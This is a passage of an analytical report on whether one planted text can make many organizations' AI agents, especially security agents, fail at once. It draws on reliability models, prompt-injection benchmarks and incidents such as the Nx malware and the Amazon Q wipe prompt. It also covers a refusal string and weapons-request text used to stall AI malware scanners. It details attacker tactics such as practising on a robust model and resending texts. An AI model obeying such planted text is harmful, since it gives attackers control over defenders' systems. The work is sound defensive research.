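Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by two different methods, A and B. An input can be hard for one method and easy for the other, so the variance becomes a covariance:

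chance that both fail = (average of *d* for A) × (average of *d* for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose methods A and B have the same number of hard inputs but share only half of them. Two programs, one from each method, then fail together on one input in 8,000 instead of one in 4,000. If the methods share no hard inputs, the two programs never fail together.

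Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, but they expected two different methods to do better than one if both produce equally reliable programs. Similarly, two agents built on different models should be harder to fool with one text than two built on the same model. But even if the models shared no weaknesses, an attacker might fool both agents by putting two texts in one email, one for each model.

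### The attacker chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random, as in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the hard ones. In the example where 0.1% of inputs are hard, a random input makes an average of 0.5 out of 1,000 programs fail, while a hard one makes about 500 fail. On a hard input, two programs both fail one time in four, which is a million times the rate expected in ordinary use if failures were independent. An agent that rarely fails in daily work can therefore still be easy to attack.

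In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much the choice of input affects an attack's success. The strongest existing attack on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for that model using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks there. The new attacks also worked in three other settings, including a simulated bank, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's own system.

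The gap remains with newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attack texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers made up to 64 attempts, revising the text in response to the agent, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

Attacks succeeded less often when they required the agent to change something, as a response action does. Even with revised texts, they worked on 8% of such tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, though they worked on 84% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers fooled all seven agents on 28% of all tasks. If the agents had failed independently, that figure would have been at most 13%, so some tasks were harder to defend than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. But the researchers tuned the texts to each agent separately, so this doesn't show that one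 text would have fooled all seven.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't refine a text by testing it on the system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But they may be able to practise privately on their own copy of a commercial product.

Practice helps the attacker more when the agents are more alike. In the example of 120 agents with 20% susceptibility, an attacker who discards texts until one works on a practice copy needs five tries on average. If all the agents are identical to the copy, all 120 fail. If the agents come from five products, the 24 that use the practice product fail, along with about 19 others on average. If every agent responds independently, the attacker learns nothing about the others from practice, and an average of 24 fail, the same as without practice.

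Similarity between the agents therefore affects the spread of the results and also raises the average number of failures if the attacker can practise. Practising on a robust model may be particularly useful, since *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

### Sending the same text again

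The randomness in a model's answers offers little protection if the attacker can keep sending the text. Suppose an agent takes the harmful action on 5% of readings. Over 20 independent readings, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Among 120 such agents, an average of 6 would take the action after one reading, and 77 would have done so after 20. Correct decisions on the other readings don't undo the harm, because an isolated server stays isolated until somebody releases it.

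This calculation assumes that every agent has a 5% chance of failing each time it reads the text. If 5% of agents always obey the text and the rest never do, 20 readings still produce only 6 victims. Lasting differences between agents can protect some of them permanently, while randomness within each agent mostly delays failure.

Tests show a mixture of the two. When CAISI tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks evidently remained difficult however often the testers tried.

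The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Repeated attempts help an attacker, but assuming they are independent overstates how much.

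Defenders can also use repetition. If an agent asks its model three times and acts only when all three answers agree, a 5% error rate falls to about 0.01%, provided the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help against a text that works every time.

The same limit applies to using several AI reviewers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models it with the beta factor, which in reliability engineering is the share of failures that have a common cause. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions, and half of those misses have a cause that affects every reviewer. Three reviewers together would miss about 10%, whereas three independent ones would miss 0.8%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that a second agent running the same model adds "almost no independent evidence".

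### Whose design it is

The failures are correlated "by design" in the sense that the attacker plans their shared cause. The attacker looks for a text that many agents handle badly and sends it to all of them, whereas hard inputs to ordinary software turn up by accident.

The agents are similar because vendors and customers choose the same models, default instructions and log formats, usually to save money and make systems easier to maintain. The attacker doesn't create this similarity and can't decide which organizations let their agents act alone.

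The figure of 24 depends heavily on these choices. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using survey and test results from earlier sections.

| Assumption | Average number of failures |
|---|---|
| Original example | 24 |
| 5% of organizations let the agent act, near the low end of the surveys | 4 |
| 14% let the agent act, near the high end | 11 |
| Susceptibility is 0.1%, the average for Claude Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.1 |
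| Susceptibility is 86%, the rate for Llama 3.3 in Shah's test | 103 |

Susceptibility makes the biggest difference, and the best single text may succeed more often than the 0.1% average. The surveys suggest that fewer than 30% of organizations let agents act, at least in 2026.

Multiplying the percentages also requires each one to describe the organizations left after the previous step. The 20%, for example, must apply to the 120 agents that read the text and can act on it. The true figure could be much lower if organizations that allow automatic action also test their agents more carefully, or higher if those organizations are less cautious.

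If a warning stops half of the agents before they read the text, the average number of failures per attack falls from 24 to 12. But *r* still determines whether most attacks cause about 12 failures or a rare few cause many more, and the tests of defensive agents described so far didn't measure *r*.

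## Do different organizations' agents fail on the same text?

A text that fools a robust model will often fool less robust models too. But the same text may fail in a different product or in a longer log. Most of the evidence comes from coding, office and web agents rather than defensive ones.

### The monoculture argument

Computer security has had a similar debate before. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance made the whole internet less safe. They compared it to monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy an entire crop. Their argument has four steps:

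1. Most computers run the same operating system.
2. Copies of a program have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on the others.
3. The computers share a network, so the attack can reach them all quickly.
4. Other operating systems have different flaws, so a mixture would limit the damage.

They wanted governments to intervene, according to a summary by the digital rights group EDRi.

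Critics doubted that Windows computers were so alike. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that the Blaster worm did little harm to companies that had firewalls on individual machines or had installed the available patch. Another reply is that a supplier can repair identical systems all at once.

Critics also doubted that a mixture of software would be safer. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that smaller suppliers' software would not necessarily be more secure, and that companies had become good at recovering from attacks. A column in Communications of the ACM noted that predictions of greater reliability assume redundancy and independence. For example, two different pumps make a plant more reliable if either can do the whole job and they are unlikely to fail together.

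Organizations usually lack that redundancy. If an agent isolates one hospital's main server, that hospital isn't helped by another hospital using a different model. Differences between organizations' models can only reduce how many organizations are harmed on the same day, which still matters to patients who need to go to another hospital.

Log4Shell showed that one text can reach a great many organizations. Whether the rest of the monoculture argument applies to defensive agents depends on how many organizations use the same agents and how much different agents' weaknesses overlap.

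### How few companies supply the agents

A few large companies supply much of the endpoint security market, but none dominates it. Microsoft, citing the research firm IDC, says its share grew from 25.8% in 2023 to 28.6% in 2024. IDC (2023) put the six largest vendors' combined share of the corporate market at 55.2% in 2022, up from 48.7% in 2021. Yet IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented because different kinds of customers have different needs.

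The market for the underlying models is more concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. Customers of competing security vendors may therefore depend on the same model without knowing it.

By a rough calculation, two organizations are more likely to both use OpenAI than to both use Microsoft's endpoint security. Microsoft has 28.6% of endpoint security revenue. If its share of customers is the same, the chance that two randomly chosen organizations both use its product is 0.286², or about 8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of 100 large companies in which OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. The same calculation gives a 31% chance that two companies both use OpenAI. The investment firm behind the survey owns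 part of OpenAI. OpenAI also sells several models, so two of its customers may not be using the same one.

Other surveys suggest that firms' choice of models may be less concentrated. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers firms named. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These figures add up to 183%, so the average firm uses nearly two of the four, but they don't show which model a firm's security team relies on.

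The same text may make different organizations' agents fail even if they use different models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

When two models both answer a question incorrectly, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for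 random guesses.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if the models shared a company, and about 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the increases were about 7 and 5 points, respectively.

Models sold under different brand names may also be closely related. When a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

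*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies made more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. If this holds in security, buying from several leading suppliers would protect less than it seems to.

These studies didn't test planted text. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it shows whether they choose the same wrong answer, not whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. The results may be more relevant to false evidence than to planted orders, since an agent misled into blaming the login server for an attack has also chosen a plausible wrong answer.

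### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters, known as universal adversarial suffixes, that made several chatbots ignore their safety training. The method did poorly at prompt injection in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), where its average transfer success rate was 8.4%, compared with 28% for texts written by human experts.

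The best evidence on such texts comes from two public competitions run by Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, in which almost 2,000 people attempted 1.8 million attacks on agents based on 22 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on others, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. The paper warns of "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems".

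Most successful attacks in that competition were tailored to one model and task, but a significant minority were reusable. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the tested scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

After the second competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reran 2,679 successful attacks on a range of models, including two that hadn't taken part. The table shows some of the results.

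| Model | Share of the attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but there were only 44 such attacks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

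Successful attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 were therefore about as likely to work on another company's model as many attacks were to work again on the same model.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. This is another reason for an attacker to practise on a robust model, although finding a text that works on it takes more effort.

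Attacks developed on weaker models sometimes work on stronger ones too. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked an email assistant running on Phi-3 or GPT-4o mini. The same texts later worked 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and about 23% of the time on GPT-5. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write attacks against GPT-4o. Its texts succeeded in 10 of 30 tests against the more robust GPT-5.4, while three standard attack templates failed every time.

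Gray Swan's figures probably overstate how well one text would work across many organizations. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The researchers note that a real attacker would first have to discover details such as tool names. When they reran the attacks, they also kept each one in its original scenario and changed only the model, whereas real organizations differ in many other ways.

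### What local differences change

Changing an agent's job can weaken an attack without stopping it. *LLMail-Inject* took contest texts used against an email assistant and tested them on a coding agent with different instructions, surrounding data and tools. Both agents used GPT-4o. The attacks' success rate fell from 58% to 37%.

Organizations' agents also differ in their framework, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks and found that attacks succeeded 40%, 45.8% and 48.6% of the time overall. The choice of model mattered more, with success rates ranging from 40% to 75% across five models in one framework. The framework also affected which attacks worked best. Planted emails succeeded 45% of the time in one framework and 62.5% in another, while planted instruction files became slightly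 less effective. Each of these figures comes from at most 40 scenarios, so some of the difference may be chance.

Other studies found larger effects. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks hidden in an agent's tools succeeded 21.1% of the time in one framework and 63.4% in another. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) also found large differences between frameworks running the same model. It attributes them to differences in system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and in how frameworks arrange the model's input.

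An attack can also depend on a particular combination of model and framework. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested one text on simulated versions of five coding agents with different models. The text worked 26% of the time on average, but 95% of the time on the agent Cline with GPT-5. On Copilot, the rate fell from 85% to nearly zero when the researchers switched the model. They attribute the drop to Copilot's prompt, which puts all the tool descriptions on one line. By their account, this caused the text to become tuned to how one model parses it.

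#### Where the text appears

Guo and colleagues put identical text in different places. A coding agent using GPT-5.4 obeyed it 2.6 times as often in a project's README or to-do file as in a code or data file. On a different set of tasks, GPT-4o obeyed it 39.5% of the time at the start of a document or other source and 51.2% at the end. Agents might therefore obey the same text at different rates if their SIEMs arrange the same log fields in a different order, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

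Agents also differed in which sources misled them and which they opened. GPT-4o was most easily misled by web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by calendars and shared documents. In the coding tasks, Gemini opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of runs, so it rarely read text planted there.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the model version. In coding tasks, the same text succeeded 12% to 19% of the time against GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but almost never against GPT-5.6 or the Claude 5 models. An organization that delays an upgrade may therefore remain vulnerable to a text that no longer works against organizations that have upgraded.

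#### The same text in a longer log

*The blind sentinel*, from Emerging Evaluations Project, is the most relevant experiment for a SOC. The researchers planted an instruction in the user-agent field of a web log and asked five small open models to summarize suspicious activity. An attack succeeded if the summary told the analyst to report the incident to the attacker's email address. All 2,250 runs used the same system prompt and question, but the researchers varied the number of log entries, the number of planted entries and whether the planted text imitated a security event.

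| Model | Average success rate | Success rate with 50 log entries and repeated planted entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.4% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.8% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2.4% | 8% |

Phi-3 Mini was the most resistant model on average, but Llama and Gemma did better in the tests shown in the last column.

Whether the attack works could depend more on the amount of surrounding data than on the model. With ten log entries, one of them planted, the attack worked in 60.4% of runs on average and in every run on Qwen. With 50 entries, the system still passed the planted entry to the model every time, but the attack never worked on any of the five models.

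The same agent might therefore fail at a company with a quiet network and work correctly at a busy one. But a busy network is unreliable protection, because an agent investigating one alert often selects only the few entries that look relevant. Emerging Evaluations Project also notes that smaller security teams may have less data and fewer analysts to check the summaries.

The models were small and old, and the attack changed a summary rather than causing a response action. The experiment shows that surrounding data can matter a lot, but its percentages probably don't apply to current commercial products.

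Asset names and approval settings also differ between organizations, but none of these experiments isolated their effects.

### Same model, same product, same configuration

Two organizations' agents may share only a model, or they may also share a vendor's product, which usually includes the same default instructions and log processing. Some agents will also have the same configuration (permissions, approval rules and custom instructions).

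| What two organizations share | What can still differ | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, tools, input layout, local data | The same texts worked 58% of the time in one GPT-4o agent and 37% in another |
| Model and product | Permissions, approval rules, custom instructions, local data | No test of one text across customers of a security product |
| Model, product and configuration | Logs, machine names, randomness in the model's answers | In a laboratory summarizer, Qwen's failure rate fell from 100% to zero when the log grew from 10 to 50 entries |

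The most important missing evidence is on products, because a vendor controls much of what its customers' agents have in common. A vendor could collect this evidence by putting one harmless test text into copies of many customers' environments, with response actions turned off. This would measure how often the agents fail together, which can't be worked out from separate tests of the model.

Agents that share a configuration won't necessarily fail on the same text either. The logs in the laboratory experiment differed only in simple ways, while two companies' logs can differ in almost every way. An attacker would want a text that works regardless of what surrounds it, and the competitions suggest that some texts work in a fairly wide range of settings. In the 2026 competition, 63 nearly identical attacks together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

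### Would a mixture of agents be safer?

When organizations use different models, some of their agents can be much easier to fool than others. If organizations were divided equally among the five models in the table of Gray Swan's results, the average attack from that collection would fool 33.5% of their agents. If they all used Claude Opus 4.5, it would fool 2.5%.

A mixed group should do better than one that uses only Opus 4.5 when an attacker finds a text that works on Opus 4.5. If that text works reliably, the Opus-only group could lose nearly all its agents. The mixed group might still lose half or more, because such texts often work on the other models too. In this example, mixing models makes the worst attack somewhat less damaging but ordinary attacks much more successful.

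That comparison favours a single model because Opus 4.5 was far more robust than the others. A mixture would do better if its models were equally robust and had different weaknesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that AI monitors avoid a shared blind spot only if they observe things in genuinely different ways. Buying the same kind of agent from several vendors may not provide that difference.

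When many organizations use the same model, its vendor can protect them quickly by upgrading it for every customer. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. However, developing and testing a better model takes much longer than an agent needs to isolate a server, so central upgrades help most against attacks that spread slowly or are repeated. A faulty upgrade would also reach every customer at once.

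## Has one text ever affected many organizations' AI tools?

In August 2025, malware gave the same few prompts to AI coding assistants on hundreds of software developers' computers, and some of the assistants helped it look for files containing secrets to steal. The assistants weren't defensive agents, and the attacker wasn't trying to cause an outage. Malware authors have also written texts for defensive tools, but the aim was to make the tools stop reading or report that nothing was wrong.

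| Case | Intended effect | Defensive tools? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Action: wipe computers and cloud accounts | No | The code never ran |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Action: find files to steal | No | Worked in under a quarter of cases |
| Claude test string, until 2026 | Stall | Sometimes | Stopped Claude-based tools until Anthropic patched it |
| Hades packages, June 2026 | Stall | Yes, malware scanners | A similar text stopped some models in tests |

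### The Nx attack

Nx is a popular tool for building software, and developers download it from npm. On August 26, 2025, an attacker with a stolen publishing credential began releasing malicious versions of Nx packages, 19 of them in about two hours. The malware collected access tokens and other secrets from each machine and published them on the code-hosting site GitHub, under the victim's account. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, it leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users.

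The malware did all of that without AI. It also looked for three AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, and started any it found with settings meant to skip their permission checks. It then prompted the assistant to list files that might contain something valuable. The malware was already running on the machine and could prompt the assistant just as the user would, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection.

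Wiz, a cloud security company, collected data on more than a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of the assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default folder limits blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Some assistants failed because of problems such as a missing login or an account with no credit. Many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

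The malware's AI search added little to the attack. Overall, it succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files it leaked contained fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) of the security company Safety examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions, found four different prompts, and ran each one several times on a test Mac.

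| Prompt | Success on Gemini | Success on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Openly asks for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| 2. Claims to be an authorized security test | 50% | 100% |
| 3. Asks for a general file search | 0% | 20% |
| 4. Asks for a narrower file search | 50% | 50% |

These percentages come from a handful of runs each, and the 20%, for example, is two successes in ten. But the runs differed in two ways that also matter for defensive agents. With the first prompt, the result depended on the product, as every Gemini run succeeded and every Claude run failed. With some of the other prompts, results varied between runs of the same product on the same machine. In one run of the second prompt, Gemini searched an empty folder and found nothing, but in the next it searched more widely and listed 408,000 files.

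Wiz found that the second prompt's mention of "penetration testing" led to refusals on real victims' computers, but in McCarty's tests Claude carried out the prompt every time. Wiz's finding is better evidence of what happened in August, since McCarty used one computer and published the results three weeks later.

McCarty concluded that the attacker was testing the prompts on live victims, because anyone who had tried the third prompt on Gemini beforehand would have seen it fail. A more careful attacker could have sent each product the prompt that worked best on it. The low success rate therefore seems partly due to this attacker's carelessness, and it doesn't reliably predict how well the next attacker could do.

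### The Amazon Q extension

A month earlier, somebody had put a far more destructive prompt into an official Amazon product. The Amazon Q extension adds an AI coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code, and its source code is public. According to SC Media (2025), the person who took responsibility proposed a change to that code on July 13, 2025, and received administrator access. Four days later, Amazon released version 1.84.0 with the person's prompt, which instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

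People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since it first appeared, but that total doesn't show how many received this version.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the malicious code reached customers. A syntax error prevented it from running, so it changed nothing on their systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, traced the intrusion to a GitHub token that gave too much access. It replaced the token, removed the code and released a clean version.

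The hacker, however, claimed to have made the prompt ineffective on purpose. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". Either way, the incident doesn't show whether Q would have followed the prompt, because Q never received it.

If the code had run, this would have been the closest case to one text causing destruction at many organizations. But the text reached customers through a vendor's release, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, so Amazon could withdraw it.

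### A test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that made Claude refuse to answer, so developers could test how their software handled refusals. The string also worked when a stranger put it somewhere Claude would read it, such as a web page, a support ticket or a log.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that one copy of the string could block a conversation until somebody removed it. Many applications save a conversation and send it back to the model with each new request, so every request after the string was saved would fail too. An attacker could also use the string to learn that a product used Claude, which would help in choosing further attacks.

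Several people have used the refusal string outside the laboratory. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes a scheduled Claude agent that stopped whenever it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where somebody had posted the string. The blogger aphyr, tired of AI-written spam, added it to every page of a blog to keep Claude from reading them. Frichette lists malware that contained it.

This text was almost a pure shared trigger for a stall. The attacker didn't have to tailor it to a company's data or instructions, and it didn't stall other vendors' models. Agents built on Claude were nearly identical in how they responded to it. A SOC agent built on Claude could have stalled on a log entry containing the text, though none of these accounts describes that happening in a SOC.

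Anthropic's documentation included the string in 2025, and it kept working for months. Then Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour centrally, and by May 2026 the string no longer worked.

### Texts written for malware scanners

Malware authors began by trying to suppress detection. In 2025, Check Point Research found malware containing an instruction for any AI analysing it to report that it had found no malware. The malware appeared to be a test. When The Stack gave the instruction to several chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar followed it, but Claude didn't. Koi, a security company, found an npm package whose code included a sentence saying the package was legitimate. Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a scanner.

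In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its own network that contained thousands of lines of assurances to AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes tests of similar assurances on seven models. The assurances made some models miss more malicious scripts, but they often had the opposite effect because models treated the insistence as a sign of fraud.

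Attackers then tried to stall many scanners at once. Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that steals developers' credentials, and some versions spread themselves through package registries. On June 8, 2026, attackers released part of a new wave, called Hades, on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 60 malicious files in 37 packages, including real tools used in genetics research.

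The malware began with a long comment, which is text in a program that the computer skips. The comment contained fake instructions and requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Socket concluded that the attackers wanted AI scanners to refuse these requests and stop before they reached the malicious code.

StepSecurity (2026) described the text differently, as an order to call the package clean, which would make it an attempt at suppression. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) repeats this description. But Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, quotes part of the text from one of the packages StepSecurity examined, and the quoted part is a request for weapons instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, also describes the text as such a request. A stall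 is therefore the better-supported explanation, although a long text could have included both the order and the request.

#### Which models stopped

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a related Shai-Hulud sample from npm that opened with text resembling secret weapons documents. Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, gave the same file to several models:

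| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup tested | Stalled |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | Stalled |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model run locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

The models that stalled had often begun to recognize the malware. As their answers appeared, Cohen saw them mention the suspicious code before a separate safety filter replaced the answer with a refusal. Gemini's two results show that customers of the same model can get different outcomes depending on how they connect to it.

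Claude models were among the hardest to control with planted commands in the earlier tests, but Claude was the easiest to stall here. A company that chooses a model because it resists harmful commands may therefore be more vulnerable to stalls. Using a mixture of models could help more against stalls than against over-response, because a scanner running on another model could finish the analysis.

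A stall helps malware only if the scanner treats a refusal as a pass or nobody checks the file in another way. Socket notes that ordinary detection methods still worked on the Hades packages. The security company Endor Labs, where Raj works, says six of the packages were in quarantine within 30 minutes of publication. None of these companies names an organization whose scanner let Hades through because of the text.

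### What lies behind "more than 90 organizations"

CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organizations. The prompts made the tools generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

The announcement doesn't name the incidents, mention defensive tools or state whether the organizations received the same text. The activity it describes closely resembles the Nx attack, in which malware gave victims' own AI assistants prompts about credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. If most of the 90 organizations were Nx victims, the two figures would be counts of the same event. That is only a guess, but it is a reason not to add them together.

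### Why is there no case of mass over-response?

None of these companies or researchers reports a case in which an attacker's text made defensive agents at many organizations isolate machines, delete data or block traffic. An event as large as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage would have been hard to miss, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. A company whose agent isolates the wrong server may record it as an ordinary mistake and never discuss it with other victims.

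Attackers have provoked large defensive shutdowns in other ways. On June 5, 2026, a Shai-Hulud attacker used a contributor's compromised account to plant malicious settings files in a Microsoft project. GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories, according to Zscaler, which doesn't attribute the decision to an AI agent. The threat was real, so this wasn't clearly an over-response, but one intrusion made a lot of useful code temporarily unavailable.

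The lack of a case could mean that attackers haven't had the opportunity or that they have little to gain. Few organizations let a language-model agent act without approval, so opportunity has been limited. If that is the main reason, the danger will grow as organizations give their agents more authority, but it will grow more slowly if attackers have little to gain.

#### Who would gain

Governments have the clearest motive, at least during a war or crisis. In 2017, malware called NotPetya destroyed data at companies around the world and brought in almost no ransom. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. A government willing to do that might also turn an enemy's defensive agents against their owners. At other times, most governments would rather spy, and an outage could draw investigators to the systems their spies are using. CrowdStrike reports a 266% increase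 in state-linked attacks on cloud systems to gather intelligence.

Extortionists could threaten to trigger a company's agents repeatedly unless it paid. The Hades attackers used a similar threat, which discouraged defenders from responding. According to StepSecurity, their malware checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and tried to delete the owner's files if somebody had revoked it. Raj says the malware ran the same deletion commands to destroy evidence before it sent the stolen data, so the two analyses disagree about when it ran them.

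A threat that relies on the victim's own agent is weaker, because the victim can turn off automatic responses. But doing so slows the victim's response to real attacks, which would help an extortionist who broke in at the same time.

An intruder might want to cause a distraction, though suppressing detection would usually suit them better. Confusing the security team for half an hour could be enough. CrowdStrike puts the average "breakout time", from an attacker's first access to the spread to other machines, at 29 minutes in 2025, and in one intrusion data began leaving within four minutes. However, an agent that isolates machines might also cut off the intruder, and an outage draws the attention of more staff. It is also unclear why somebody attacking one company would send the text to thousands, unless to keep the vendor's support staff and outside incident-response firms busy.

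Some attackers just want attention. On May 12, 2026, the group behind the earlier Shai-Hulud attacks released its code for anyone to use. Zscaler reports that an announcement on a criminal forum offered $1,000 for the largest supply-chain attack built with it. The Amazon Q hacker also appears to have been more interested in making a point than in making money. Such attackers may be less skilled than government hackers, but they need only one text that works, and they may copy it from someone else.

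#### Why others might not bother

Mass isolation would be easy to notice, and most intruders try to stay unnoticed. Wiz thinks the Nx attacker took care to avoid exposure, for example by publishing the stolen data through victims' public GitHub accounts instead of renting a server. The attacker was hiding their identity, but anyone could see that an attack was under way. Someone who puts a text in thousands of web requests could also hide their identity by sending the requests through other people's machines.

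A widely used text would also stop working once vendors learned of it. That should deter an attacker who spent a long time finding a text that beats a robust model, since such texts are scarce, but it matters less to someone who plans to use the text only once. The method can outlast any particular text. Anthropic had patched its test string by May 2026, but in June Cohen found that weapons-related text could stall Claude in every setup he tried. A vendor can block a fixed string without losing anything useful, but loosening a filter against weapons requests could have dangerous side effects.

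Isolation is usually reversible, so it wouldn't satisfy an attacker who wants permanent damage, but temporary disruption can still be useful. An intruder may need only minutes, and an interruption of a few hours can do serious harm at a hospital.

Theft generally pays better than disruption, so an attacker who could control an agent would often rather use it to steal than to disconnect a server. CrowdStrike describes a single cryptocurrency theft of $1.46 billion by a group linked to North Korea, and the Nx and Hades malware also sought credentials. But the choice depends on what the agent can do. A SOC agent may be able to isolate machines but not send files outside the company, so a text that controls it would be useful for disruption but not for theft. Sending the text costs almost nothing, so an attacker who wants disruption for its own sake doesn't need the attack to make money.

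## Which defences stop one text from triggering many agents?

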